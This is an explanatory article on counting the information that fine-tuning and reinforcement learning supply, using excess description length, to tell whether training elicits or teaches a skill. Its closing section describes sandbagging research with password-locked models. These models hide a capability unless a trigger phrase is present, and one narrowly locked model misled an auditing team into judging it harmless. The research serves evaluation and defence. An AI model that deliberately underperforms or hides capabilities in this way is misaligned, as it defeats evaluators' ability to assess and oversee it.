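# Counting the bits supplied by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to tell elicitation from teaching

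## What elicitation, teaching and bits mean

Elicitation and teaching are two explanations for why a language model gets better at a task after further training. A language model is a neural network that predicts text, and its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Suppose a model fails a chemistry test, its developers train it briefly on a few hundred worked answers, and it then passes. These two scores are consistent with both explanations. The model may already have had the chemistry knowledge and lacked only a cue to use it, in which case the training *elicited* the skill. Or the weights may have held nothing that could produce the right answers, in which case the training *taught* the skill.

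If fine-tuning elicits a skill rather than teaching it, evaluators can't treat the model's earlier failure as a lack of ability. The distinction also affects how easily other people could unlock the skill. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) warn in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that actors with few resources might elicit a latent capability with very little data and computing power, while a capability the model lacks presents a higher and more predictable barrier.

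Practitioners disagree about whether post-training usually elicits skills a model already has or teaches new ones. Interconnects' newsletter essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* favours elicitation. It compares a model to a Formula 1 car, which arrives with a chassis and an engine but gains most of its speed during the season from aerodynamics. As an example, it cites the open model OLMoE, whose average score rose from 35 to 48 between two versions while most of the original training stayed the same. Those who favour teaching point to mathematics datasets on which models kept improving up to 14.3 million training examples, which looks more like teaching than elicitation. The essay grants that later training can teach, and that the hard part is knowing when a skill is entirely new. Counting the information that training supplies is one way to try to tell.

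### Two ways to train a model further

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across an enormous body of text. Any later training is post-training. The *base model* is the model before the training whose effect researchers want to judge. Often it has had only pretraining, but a model that has already gone through one round of post-training can be the base model for the next.

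In *supervised fine-tuning* the model learns to imitate demonstrations. For each token of a demonstration, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability that the model gives to that token. Li and Liu (2026) observe in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that the same procedure can fit answers from people, a stronger model or a lengthy search, so the method alone doesn't show whether the training elicits or teaches.

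In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates its own answers. One complete attempt, ending in a reward, is an *episode*, or rollout. With *verifiable rewards*, an automatic check, such as comparison with a known answer or a unit test for code, gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. The usual training method is a *policy gradient*, where "policy" means the model's probabilities over possible answers. The procedure samples several answers to one problem, scores them, subtracts the group's average from each score, and adjusts the weights to make above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer has an adjusted score of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every adjusted score is zero and the problem has no effect on the weights.

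A model's *pass rate* on a problem is the probability p that a single attempt succeeds. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which for independent attempts equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a pass rate of 1/1,024, a single attempt almost always fails, but at least one of 1,024 attempts succeeds about 63% of the time. Researchers therefore use pass@k to look for skills that a base model shows only occasionally.

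### Bits, surprise and entropy

A *bit* is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Ten bits settle a choice among 2^10, or 1,024, equally likely possibilities. An outcome with probability p carries log2(1/p) bits when it occurs, which is called its *surprise*. An outcome that was sure to happen carries zero bits, a fair coin flip carries one, and an outcome with probability 1/1,024 carries ten.

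The loss in supervised fine-tuning can already be read as a number of bits. The loss on a token is the logarithm of one over the probability that the model gave to it. Donoway and colleagues explain that this is also the length of the shortest code for that token if the code relies on the model's predictions. A demonstration therefore takes few bits to transmit if the model could have predicted it, and many if it is unfamiliar.

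*Entropy* is the average surprise over all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For a yes-or-no outcome it is

p × log2(1/p) + (1 − p) × log2(1/(1 − p)),

which reaches its maximum of one bit at p = 1/2 and falls towards zero as the outcome becomes predictable either way. People often shorten this to "a yes-or-no reward carries at most one bit", and the shortened version is true only of the average. Take the model with a pass rate of 1/1,024 again. A success carries 10 bits. A failure, which everyone expected, carries about 0.0014. Since failures are so much more common, the average comes to roughly 0.011 bits per attempt, even though the one success in the pile is worth ten.

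It is also easy to make this mistake in the other direction. Donoway and colleagues describe a learner who is weighing m possible rules and sees one example that fits only one of them. That example removes log2(m) bits of uncertainty, even if its label is a plain yes or no. This is right for a single lucky example, but they also say that the *mutual information* between label and rule, the average amount that one reveals about the other, can be that large when the label has little entropy. It cannot, because mutual information never exceeds the entropy of either one. A yes-or-no label can therefore supply at most one bit on average, even though a learner may sometimes get ten bits from a single label.

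### Naming a stored procedure or spelling out a new one

Suppose the weights of a base model hold 1,024 procedures for answering questions, and a bare prompt leaves all of them equally likely. A trainer who wants one of them can specify it with 10 bits, which is ten yes-or-no answers that each rule out half of the remaining candidates. Now suppose the procedure the trainer wants is not in the weights, nothing there helps to build it, and its shortest full description is 50,000 bits long. The trainer then has to supply all 50,000 bits. Selecting an existing procedure takes far fewer bits than transmitting a new one, so the number of bits supplied is evidence of which took place.

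Real selections can take very few bits. Donoway and colleagues note that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all acceptable replies to "What is 2 + 2?", depending on what the questioner wants, and that one example may be enough to show which. A new procedure that chains five of the 1,024 stored ones falls between elicitation and teaching. The model has never combined them in that way, but specifying the chain takes only about 50 bits, far fewer than specifying a procedure from scratch.

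Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turn this picture into a definition. The complexity of a task at a given score is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that reaches the score. Its conditional complexity is the length of the shortest such program that can use the model's weights, without counting the weights toward that length. The information the model holds about the task is the complexity minus the conditional complexity.

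No procedure can find the shortest program in every case, so the researchers looked for short ones and reported their lengths as upper bounds on the minimum. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems, their three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% with no help. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Knowledge of English and arithmetic does not fit into 545 bytes, so nearly everything the solutions required must already have been in the weights.

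However, when the count is only an upper bound, a small count is much stronger evidence of elicitation than a large count is of teaching. A short program that works proves that few bits suffice, but failing to find one doesn't prove that many are needed, because a better method might have succeeded. Direct comparisons do show the expected gap between elicitation and teaching. *Bits That Count* measures learning by excess description length, which is the number of generalizable bits a model absorbs from a training set. It reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, in many cases a few bits from a single example.

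### Three different things to count

The question "How many bits did the training supply?" is ambiguous, and arguments about it often go wrong because the two sides count different things.

*Signal information* is what the demonstrations or rewards could have conveyed to the model. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines of fine-tuning methods that use fewer resources, puts typical training text at around one bit per token, so a thousand-token demonstration carries about a thousand bits. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per episode on average, however long the episode. Both figures are upper limits on what the model can learn from the signal, and it may learn much less. If someone labels 10,000 questions by flipping a coin, the labels carry 10,000 bits, but none of them help the model answer a new question.

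*Update size* is the number of bits needed to write down the change in the weights for a reader who already has the base model. This number depends heavily on the encoding. SmolLM3, the smallest model that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested, has three billion weights, so even one bit per weight comes to 3 × 10^9 bits, about a hundred times the size of their whole mathematics training set. Anyone with the base model, the training set and the exact training recipe could rerun the training and recover the new weights, so the file of weight changes is much larger than the information it contains. The same mismatch occurs in reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, for at most 320,000 bits of reward. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small added set of parameters, and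 the smallest such set for that model still had 3 million parameters.

*Output shift* is how far training has moved the model's answers. The standard measure is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. If the base model gives answer y with probability p(y) and the trained model gives it with probability q(y), the divergence is the average of log2(q(y)/p(y)) over answers drawn from the trained model. This equals the average number of extra bits needed to encode the trained model's answers with a code designed for the base model instead of one designed for the trained model. Suppose training removes all the wrong answers to a problem and leaves the correct ones in their old proportions. Each correct answer becomes 1/(pass rate) times as likely as before, so the divergence is exactly log2(1/(pass rate)). That is one bit if the base model's pass rate was 50%, and ten bits if it was 1/1,024.

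The three counts can come apart in almost any combination:

- A small signal can produce a large output shift, because one choice applies everywhere. If ten bits pick out a stored procedure that the base model would have used once in 1,024 times, the answers to every prompt shift by about ten bits, and over a thousand prompts the shifts add up to 10,000.
- A small update can do the same. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* describes experiments in which training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.
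- A large update can leave the outputs exactly where they were. Reordering the units inside a layer of a neural network, along with their connections, changes a great many weights and no answers at all.
- A large signal can leave the outputs nearly unmoved, as with the coin-flip labels: a model that began at 50/50 has no reason to predict anything else on new questions.

A large change in behaviour therefore doesn't prove that training taught the model much. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a researcher's blog post, uses this point to explain why RL works despite supplying so few bits. It argues that all the bits in the reward concern success at the task, whereas most of the bits in ordinary text concern something else. A few reward bits can therefore be enough when the target behaviour is close to the base model's, though the post concedes that they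 would contribute little to learning a language from scratch.

### What it takes to have a skill

All of this assumes that one can say whether the base model already had the skill. In a literal sense it always did, because a language model gives some nonzero probability to every possible string of tokens, including a correct proof of any theorem that has one. Li and Liu therefore replace bare possibility with *accessible support*, the behaviours that a model can produce in practice within a finite budget. Which behaviours count depends on the base model, the sampling method, the computing budget, and whether a check can recognise a good answer. A solution that turns up once in a thousand attempts is within reach for a laboratory that can run that many and has a unit test to find it, but effectively out of reach for a user who reads only the first reply.

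Whether a capability counts as latent depends as much on the permitted tools as on the budget. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as latent if it can be brought out by prompting or by steering, which means adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs. If the model needs explicit training, the capability counts as absent. Under that rule, a skill that surfaces only after training on one example was absent, although it would be classed as elicited under a count of bits. The result can also depend on which of the permitted tools is used. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers built models with skills hidden behind a password. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden skills but steering did not, so an evaluator using only steering would have wrongly reported that the models lacked them.

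Nor is there an obvious line between a rare skill and a missing one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds on the pass rate, one so close to zero that success is a statistical impossibility and a higher one for problems that the model solves reliably, which leaves a band of problems in between. Training can carry a problem across that band abruptly. Li and Liu work through the common form of reinforcement learning that rewards success but charges a penalty, with strength β, for divergence from the base model. The ideal result multiplies the base probability of each answer by e^(reward/β) and rescales. For a pass rate of 1/1,024 and a reward of 1 for success, β = 0.2 brings the pass rate to about 13%, and β = 0.1 brings it to about 96%. On a chart that would look like the birth of an ability, yet the formula only reweights answers that the base model already gave.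 (Actual training gets there only if it samples some of the rare successes along the way.)

Li and Liu consider tasks that require a long run of unlikely intermediate steps a harder case, because ordinary sampling goes wrong before it reaches an answer. They argue that these tasks require combining reward with search, tools or feedback on individual steps, and they count the result as closer to creation.

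Vergara-Browne and colleagues likewise found no principled number of bits below which a change counts as superficial, and plotted the whole curve of score against program length. With a program of 4,358 bits, Olmo3-32B scored 72.2% on GSM8K. Reaching 78.4% took about 1.2 million bits, and much longer programs added little.

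## Measuring how much a model absorbs from demonstrations

Looking for the shortest program that raises a model's score is slow, and someone may always find a shorter one. Bits are easier to count in supervised fine-tuning, because every training run already produces a loss, in bits, for each example. Donoway and colleagues use these losses to compute excess description length (EDL), the number of generalizable bits a model absorbs.

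### Sending the labels instead of the weights

EDL rests on *prequential coding*, a way of compressing data one item at a time with a model that learns along the way. (The word is a contraction of "predictive sequential".) Here each item is an input, such as a question, together with a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The current model reads the first question and gives a probability to every possible answer. If the correct label has probability p, encoding it costs log2(1/p) bits.
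2. The model trains on that question and label, which changes its weights slightly.
3. The updated model reads the second question, and its new probabilities determine what the second label costs.
4. This continues to the end of the dataset, and the costs add up to a total.

A label with probability 1/16 takes 4 bits to encode. If training on it helps the model give the next label a probability of 1/2, that label takes 1 bit. The total over all the labels is called the *prequential minimum description length*, or MDL, though it may not be the true minimum because another training recipe might give a shorter code. Real training usually processes examples in batches, so one calculates the code length of every label in a batch before the model trains on any of them.

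Donoway and colleagues explain the total with a story in which Alice wants to give Bob a copy of a model she has fine-tuned. Bob already has the base model, all the questions and the exact training recipe, including the random seed, so Alice can send him just the labels instead of the weights, which could take billions of bits. She encodes the first label using the base model's probabilities, and Bob can decode it because his copy gives the same probabilities. Both then train on that label, which keeps their copies identical, and Alice encodes the second label with the updated model. After the last label, Bob has everything he needs to rebuild Alice's trained model. If the recipe calls for more passes through the data, he runs them himself and Alice sends nothing more.

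The total does not count the bits in the questions, which Bob is given, so it leaves out any information about the task that the questions alone reveal.

Perez, Kiela and Cho had earlier used the same protocol in *Rissanen Data Analysis* (2021) to find out which capabilities help with a dataset. They gave a capability to both Alice and Bob and checked whether Alice could then send the labels in fewer bits. For questions about pictures, such as whether there are more cubes than spheres, supplying the two counts made the code shorter. They also trained the same network design on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers draw on two Wikipedia paragraphs, both from scratch and after pretraining on text. Depending on the hints supplied, sending the labels took roughly 500 to 700 kilobits with the network trained from scratch and 120 to 180 kilobits with the pretrained one, because Alice didn't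 have to send what the network had already learned in pretraining.

### From the total cost to the bits absorbed

The total alone doesn't distinguish elicitation from teaching, because part of it is surprise that training can't remove. Many questions have several acceptable answers, and even an excellent model can't predict which one the dataset will contain. Every extra label adds some of this surprise, so the total keeps growing after the model has stopped learning.

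Whitney and colleagues ran into this problem in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020), where they compared the internal features of networks by how easily a predictor could learn from them. Comparisons based on MDL were sensitive to the size of the dataset. Their remedy, *surplus description length* (SDL), sets a target loss and counts only the bits spent above it. As Donoway and colleagues define it, the target is the lowest loss that any setting of the weights could reach, which is usually unknown. They therefore subtract the loss that the trained model actually reaches on new questions:

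EDL = (sum of first-pass losses) − n × (final test loss)

Here n is the number of training labels. A first-pass loss is the loss on a label before the model has trained on it, and the final test loss is the average number of bits per label on held-out questions from the same source. A trained model can't have a lower test loss than the best possible model, so EDL is never larger than this version of SDL, and the two are equal when training reaches the optimum.

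Suppose there are 100 labels, the base model's loss is 4 bits per label, and the trained model's test loss is 0.5 bits per label. The formula subtracts 100 × 0.5 = 50 bits in both of the following cases.

- If one example is enough to bring the loss down, the first label costs 4 bits and the other 99 cost half a bit each. The total is 53.5 bits and EDL is 3.5.
- If the loss falls in a straight line over all 100 examples, the average label costs about 2.25 bits. The total is about 225 bits and EDL is about 175.

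These runs have the same loss before and after training, yet one model absorbed fifty times as many bits as the other. On a graph of loss against examples seen, EDL is the area between the curve and its final level, which is a sliver for one run and a large triangle for the other. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses nearly the same area as the description length of the final model, so a model counts as simple if it takes few examples to learn.

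The subtraction matters more as the dataset grows. If both runs continue to 10,000 labels with the loss flat at half a bit per label, the totals are 5,003.5 and about 5,175 bits, less than 4% apart, but the EDLs are still 3.5 and 175 bits.

Further passes through the same examples add nothing to the total, since Bob already has the labels, but they can raise EDL by lowering the final test loss. If the loss stayed at 4 bits for the whole first pass and fell to 0.5 only after many repetitions, EDL would be 350. Too many passes lower EDL by raising the test loss again. Suppose the fast learner in the first case keeps training until it starts to memorize, and its test loss rises from 0.5 to 0.6. EDL is then 53.5 − 60 = −6.5 bits. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL can't be negative on average as long as no training step is expected to make the model worse on new questions. They treat a negative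 average as a sign that training made the model generalize worse.

### Labels with nothing to learn, and rules that rarely apply

Donoway and colleagues test whether EDL behaves sensibly on several imaginary learners. The easiest case is a dataset with random labels drawn from k equally likely options. The best possible prediction needs log2(k) bits per label, and training can't reduce that. A well-calibrated model uses log2(k) bits per label from beginning to end, so the total equals the amount subtracted and EDL is zero, as it should be for the coin-flip labels of the previous section.

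The result depends on "well-calibrated". A base model that expects a paragraph of prose, and instead gets "yes" or "no" at random, can still learn that the answers are always one of those two words. This helps on new questions, so EDL is positive. A model that memorizes the flips may become confident about new ones for no reason, which raises its test loss and can push EDL below zero. (The paper's proof puts the net effect of memorizing at about zero, which is too kind to a badly overtrained model.)

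A low EDL can mean either that the model needed little from the training data or that it learned nothing, as happens with random labels. Evaluators also have to check whether the test score improved.

EDL can also be low when a model has changed substantially on a small part of the task. If a rule saves 3.5 bits on each of the 1% of questions it applies to, learning it lowers the average loss by only 0.035 bits. A model could therefore become much better at the one kind of question that worries a safety evaluator while EDL for the whole test barely changed. Measuring EDL separately on those questions would show the improvement.

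### One example that rules out many hypotheses

The most important toy model for elicitation is a learner that weighs m possible rules and sees one example that fits only one of them. The previous section explained why Donoway and colleagues are wrong that the average information in a label can exceed the label's entropy. Their formal proposition about this learner makes the opposite error, setting too low a limit on how much one example can add to EDL. The limit it gives is the smaller of log2(k) and log2(m) bits, where k is the number of possible labels.

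That limit applies on average, so a single label can exceed it. If only one of 1,024 equally likely rules gives the answer "yes" to a question, a "yes" label conveys 10 bits, while the proposition's limit is one.

The proposition also describes a case in which an example takes log2(k) bits but resolves log2(m) bits of uncertainty, where k is the number of labels and m is the number of rules. The two amounts are equal under the case's own conditions, so the example can't resolve more bits than it takes. The conditions are that only one rule predicts the observed label and that the same number of rules, m/k, predicts each label. Together they require m/k to equal 1, so m equals k.

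The argument that one example can elicit a skill still holds after this correction, because most demonstrations aren't yes-or-no labels. If 1,024 stored procedures each give a different answer to some question, a single demonstrated answer carries 10 bits and identifies the procedure every time. With yes-or-no labels, the learner would need at least ten examples on average. This suggests that a trainer who wants to elicit a skill with few examples should choose questions to which the model's stored procedures give different answers.

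### Learning many concepts, and learning the format before the skill

Donoway and colleagues represent teaching by a task with K separate concepts. Each training example concerns one concept at random, and one example is enough to learn it. Knowing a concept saves Δ bits on each question about it. After a handful of examples, most test questions still concern concepts the learner has never seen, so the test loss has hardly fallen and EDL is small. As the learner meets more of the concepts, the gap between its early losses and its final loss widens. EDL after n examples is approximately

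K × Δ × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)].

The table below applies the formula to 100 concepts worth 3.5 bits each and compares the result with the fast learner from earlier, whose loss drops from 4 to 0.5 bits after one example.

| Training examples | EDL when one example is enough | Per example | EDL with 100 concepts | Per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 bits | 0.35 | 1.6 bits | 0.16 |
| 100 | 3.5 bits | 0.035 | 92 bits | 0.92 |
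| 179 | 3.5 bits | 0.020 | 187 bits | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 bits | 0.0035 | 350 bits | 0.35 |

For the fast learner, EDL per example falls from the start because a fixed amount of information is spread over more examples. For the learner with 100 concepts, it rises, peaks at about 1.79 examples per concept, and then falls. Donoway and colleagues use this difference in shape to tell elicitation from teaching. On a tiny dataset, the shape is more informative than total EDL. With ten examples, the learner with 100 concepts has the lower total because it has learned so little.

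However, the range of dataset sizes has to be right. Under Donoway and colleagues' formula, EDL for 100 concepts grows fastest at 100 examples, when the learner has seen about 63% of the concepts, and has already reached 94% of its ceiling by 460 examples. This conflicts with their statement that EDL accelerates as the number of examples approaches K × ln(K), where K is the number of concepts. For 100 concepts that is about 460 examples, roughly where a learner will have seen every concept. A researcher whose smallest dataset had 500 examples would see only the falling part of the curve and might mistake teaching for elicitation.

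Output format can cause the same mistake with small datasets. Suppose a model has to begin its answers with "The answer is". At first, its loss on each answer includes 2 bits from not knowing the format and 4 bits from not knowing the skill. It learns the format over 10 examples and the skill over 1,000. If both parts of the loss fall linearly, EDL per example is about 1.0 bits after 10 examples, 0.3 after 50, 2.0 after 1,000, and 0.5 after 4,000. A researcher who stopped at 50 would see a falling curve and conclude that the training was eliciting a skill, when the model had learned little besides the format.

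Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer. Researchers can also teach the format beforehand, for instance with instructions or a few worked examples in the prompt. Neither remedy fully works when format and skill are hard to separate, as in a long mathematical proof.

### What the experiments found

*Bits That Count*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is the empirical companion to this theory. Donoway and colleagues summarize its main results in their theoretical paper. The experiments tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

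Across these models and tasks, the curves had the predicted shapes. As the dataset grew, EDL per token fell steadily in elicitation but rose at first in teaching. When the researchers shuffled the labels at random, so that questions no longer matched their answers, EDL dropped to nearly zero. Shuffling leaves the amount of training unchanged, so EDL would have stayed high if it had reflected only that amount.

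On ordinary tasks, the argument can still be circular. Researchers generally can't inspect a base model to see whether it already has a skill, so if they call a case "elicitation" because its curve falls, they can't use the falling curve to confirm the label. In the strongest experiment, researchers avoided this problem by creating the prior knowledge themselves. They first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, and then measured EDL on the target task. A task that had looked like teaching now looked like elicitation, and the information threshold fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

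Elsewhere in the theoretical paper, Donoway and colleagues describe the same kind of intervention as shifting a *capacity* threshold, the number of absorbed bits per trained parameter at which methods such as LoRA begin to lag behind full fine-tuning. That factor is therefore not simply a ratio between two EDL totals. The model absorbed the bits for learning multiplication during the earlier training, which the later measurement doesn't count, so EDL depends on which model one takes as the base.

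The experiment is good evidence that prior knowledge changes the curve, because the researchers changed the knowledge and the curve changed too. It is less clear which part of the knowledge caused the change, since practice at multiplication also gives a model practice with digits and short numerical answers. A comparison with earlier training on a different arithmetic skill in the same notation would help to separate the effect of knowing multiplication from the effect of this more general practice.

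### How much the training recipe matters

The two runs in the worked example, with EDLs of 3.5 and 175 bits, could come from the same model learning the same skill at different learning rates. The learning rate controls how far each example moves the weights. At a very low rate, a model may need 100 examples to show a skill that it would have shown after one example at a higher rate. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge the problem and illustrate it with two learning rates that differ by a factor of ten. The slower run can need more bits to encode its labels even if both runs end with the same loss. They consider this dependence desirable because training methods differ in how efficiently they extract information, and they recommend keeping the method fixed in any comparison.

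A fixed training method may still suit one task better than another. As with short programs, a high count is therefore weaker evidence than a low one, because it could mean either that the model lacked the skill or that the method suited the task poorly. Trying several methods helps. Perez and colleagues let Alice train M types of model and use whichever encodes the next block of labels most compactly, which adds log2(M) bits to tell Bob which one she chose. Researchers who fine-tune a language model could choose among learning rates in a similar way.

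The count also depends on the order of the examples and the random seed, which both change the losses, so Perez and colleagues averaged their code lengths over five seeds and reported the spread. Donoway and colleagues calculate that the typical error in EDL grows with the square root of the number of examples. They infer that the relative error in EDL per example vanishes for large datasets, but this is wrong for the fast learner above, whose EDL stays at 3.5 bits however many examples it sees. If each label's code length varies by about one bit around its mean, the sum over 10,000 labels varies by about 100 bits, far more than the 3.5 bits to be detected. An error of 0.001 bits in the test loss would add another 10 bits of error. Small EDLs are therefore easier to measure by repeating the measurement many times on small datasets with different examples.

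A measure closely related to EDL has been examined more sceptically. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) estimate how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. One of their estimates is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss, for a network trained from scratch. They compare the model during training with the final model on the same training data, so much of the random variation in the labels cancels out, although overfitting could distort the result.

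Finzi and colleagues regard this estimate as useful but not rigorous. It is the length of a description of the data and the model together, minus the length of a description of the data given the model. Each length is only an upper bound on that of the shortest possible description, and the difference between two upper bounds need not be an upper or lower bound on the true difference. The argument also shows only that a short description of the model exists, and does not guarantee that anyone could decode it in the computing time allowed.

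*Requential coding* is a stricter method. A student model trains on artificial text drawn from a teacher model, and the code length counts only the divergence between the student's predictions and the teacher's. This produces an explicit description of the student, which a receiver can decode in a known amount of time. The simpler estimate was typically several times larger than the strict one, though the two usually ranked datasets similarly. The strict method typically takes 2 to 10 times as long as the simpler one.

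If the same kind of error applies to fine-tuning, it would matter little where elicitation and teaching differ by orders of magnitude. But it could easily change how we classify an intermediate case, such as a model that has most of the parts of a skill and must learn to combine them.

### Better predictions without the intended skill

EDL measures improvement in prediction, whatever the cause. Donoway and colleagues stress that the improvement might come from something like understanding, from pattern matching, or from exploiting a regularity in the data. For example, if the longest option on a science test is usually correct, a model that learns to prefer long options will have a lower loss on held-out questions from the same test. That habit will count as absorbed information under EDL, and a researcher might report that training taught the model science. Testing the model on questions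 from another source, where length doesn't predict the answer, would reveal the mistake. A low EDL doesn't show a lack of understanding either, because the model might have known the subject thoroughly before fine-tuning.

EDL as Donoway and colleagues define it also covers only supervised fine-tuning. They say that reinforcement learning and other kinds of post-training need further work. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) offers one extension, applying Finzi and colleagues' simpler estimate to small experiments in self-play, where a model learns from material it generates. But the calculation still adds up losses on training tokens, so it measures what a model can learn by predicting text. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the new information comes from a score that the model does not predict, so there is no first-pass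 loss to put into the formula.

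## Models with a skill hidden behind a password

A low count of bits is evidence of elicitation only if known cases of elicitation have low counts. This is hard to check with ordinary models because nobody knows for certain what a base model could already do. Researchers therefore build models and hide a skill in them. A *password-locked model* performs well when a certain password is in the prompt and badly when it isn't. The password contains no hint about how to solve the problem, so good answers with the password show that the skill is in the weights. If someone then trains the model to answer equally well without the password, the training has elicited the skill.

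These models come from AI safety research. *Password-locked models*, by a researcher at Redwood Research, gives two reasons to study them: to see how well evaluations work on models that "aren't trying", and to learn how well an organisation could hide what its models can do. Deliberate underperformance on a test is called *sandbagging*.

### Building the lock

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) started with a strong model and a weak one for each task. For competition mathematics, the strong model was a version of Deepseek-7B-Math (seven billion weights) fine-tuned to do the task as well as possible. The weak one was Pythia-1B (one billion weights), which they fine-tuned to imitate the strong model's solutions because otherwise it often made no real attempt at the problem.

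They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Deepseek-7B-Math on examples that paired prompts containing the password with the strong model's solutions, and all other prompts with the weak model's. The usual password, placed before and after the problem, was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the prompts with weak solutions contained a wrong password, so the model had to learn the right phrase rather than react to any odd sentence.

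By default, the resulting model did mathematics about as badly as one a seventh of its size. The researchers tried to unlock it without the password, using some problems for these attempts and others for testing.

### A handful of demonstrations

The most direct way to unlock such a model is supervised fine-tuning on good answers. Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from GPT-4 or the reference answers, and trained on the same few examples many times. The table shows how much performance this recovered on each task.

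| Task | Model with the hidden skill | Model it imitates without the password | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | One is often enough to recover most of the skill |
| MATH, a set of competition problems | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | Eight recover most of the skill |
| Explaining what is wrong with a piece of code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | A few do almost as well as 512, but even 512 fall short of the score with the password |
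| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | A few hundred |

The figure of eight for MATH comes from Krasheninnikov (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, a talk by one of the researchers.

If each of the eight solutions is 200 tokens long and carries about one bit per token, together they carry at most 1,600 bits. The number of solutions comes from the experiment, but the length is an assumption, and one bit per token is the rough figure given earlier for ordinary training text. A model that has learned to write like Pythia-1B may predict GPT-4's solutions less well than that, which would raise the number of bits per token.

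The part that generalizes is probably far smaller than 1,600 bits. Most of the information in a worked solution is specific to that problem, such as its numbers, variable names and phrasing. To solve new problems, the model only has to learn to answer as it would if the password were there. If it initially assigned that rule a probability of 1 in 1,000, ten bits would be enough to learn it. Measuring EDL on the demonstrations would give a better estimate than this guess.

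Counting in bits also helps explain why MMLU took almost forty times as many examples to unlock as MATH. Krasheninnikov points out that each MMLU example provides only one token of information, the letter of the right answer. With four options, that letter carries at most two bits on average, so 300 examples (taking 300 for "a few hundred") carry at most 600 bits. Measured in bits, MMLU may be no harder to unlock than MATH. The bit counts for both are upper limits, though, so the ratio between them means little. Greenblatt and colleagues also suggest that MMLU needs more examples because a model can memorize a one-letter answer more easily than a whole solution.

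### When the demonstrations are narrow or poor

Demonstrations from one part of a task usually unlocked the rest. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned models on 512 demonstrations from a single domain, such as one area of mathematics or one level of difficulty, and tested them on the others. On MATH this worked as well as training on examples from every domain, while on MMLU the results varied by subject. When they locked one model's coding and mathematics together, demonstrations of either skill helped unlock the other. Demonstrations from one domain still unlocked others when each had its own password, although these locks were of lower quality because the models did better without the password and worse with it.

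If a password-locked model regains its coding skill after training on mathematics, that is good evidence of elicitation, even without counting bits. Solutions to algebra problems contain very little information about how to write a working program, so the skill must have been in the model already.

However, the carry-over depends on how broadly the model hides its skills. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team hide models' skills and another try to find out which models were underperforming. The first team made two locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is ten times as large as the 2024 models. Without the password, the version called Cedar underperformed on many tasks by imitating an 8-billion-weight model, while the other, Oak, did so only on hacking challenges in which the model has to find a hidden string.

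One correct demonstration of the right task brought each model to its full performance. One demonstration on a difficult science test also improved Cedar's results on the hacking challenges by 17%. Training on other tasks barely improved Oak's hacking, and during the contest the second team wrongly concluded that Oak was harmless. A skill that doesn't return after training on something else may therefore just be locked separately.

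More demonstrations supply more bits, but they don't make up for poor quality. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on solutions written by Llama-7B, a mediocre model, the locked models became better than Llama-7B but mostly stayed well below their performance with the password, however many solutions they saw. The researchers noted that this weakened the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests for dangerous capabilities in Claude 3, which relied on fine-tuning with demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

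The shortfall on explaining bugs probably came from the demonstrations too. The strong model for that task was trained with a form of reinforcement learning, which works better there than fine-tuning on the reference explanations. When Greenblatt and colleagues used the strong model's own explanations as demonstrations, the locked model performed almost as well without the password as with it.

### Rewards without demonstrations

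Often nobody has good demonstrations, but answers can still be checked for correctness. Greenblatt and colleagues tested several methods for this case, including *expert iteration*. In each round, the locked model wrote one solution to each of 640 problems, the solutions were scored, and the model trained on the best 64. After up to 50 rounds, this recovered most of the hidden skill at writing code and explaining bugs.

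Reinforcement learning did worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which hardly ever solves a MATH problem. If fewer than 64 of the 640 solutions are right, the "best" 64 include wrong ones, and the model trains on them too. Models that imitated the stronger Pythia-7B were much easier to unlock. When the researchers locked a model to produce random tokens without the password, reinforcement learning had no good behaviour to reinforce.

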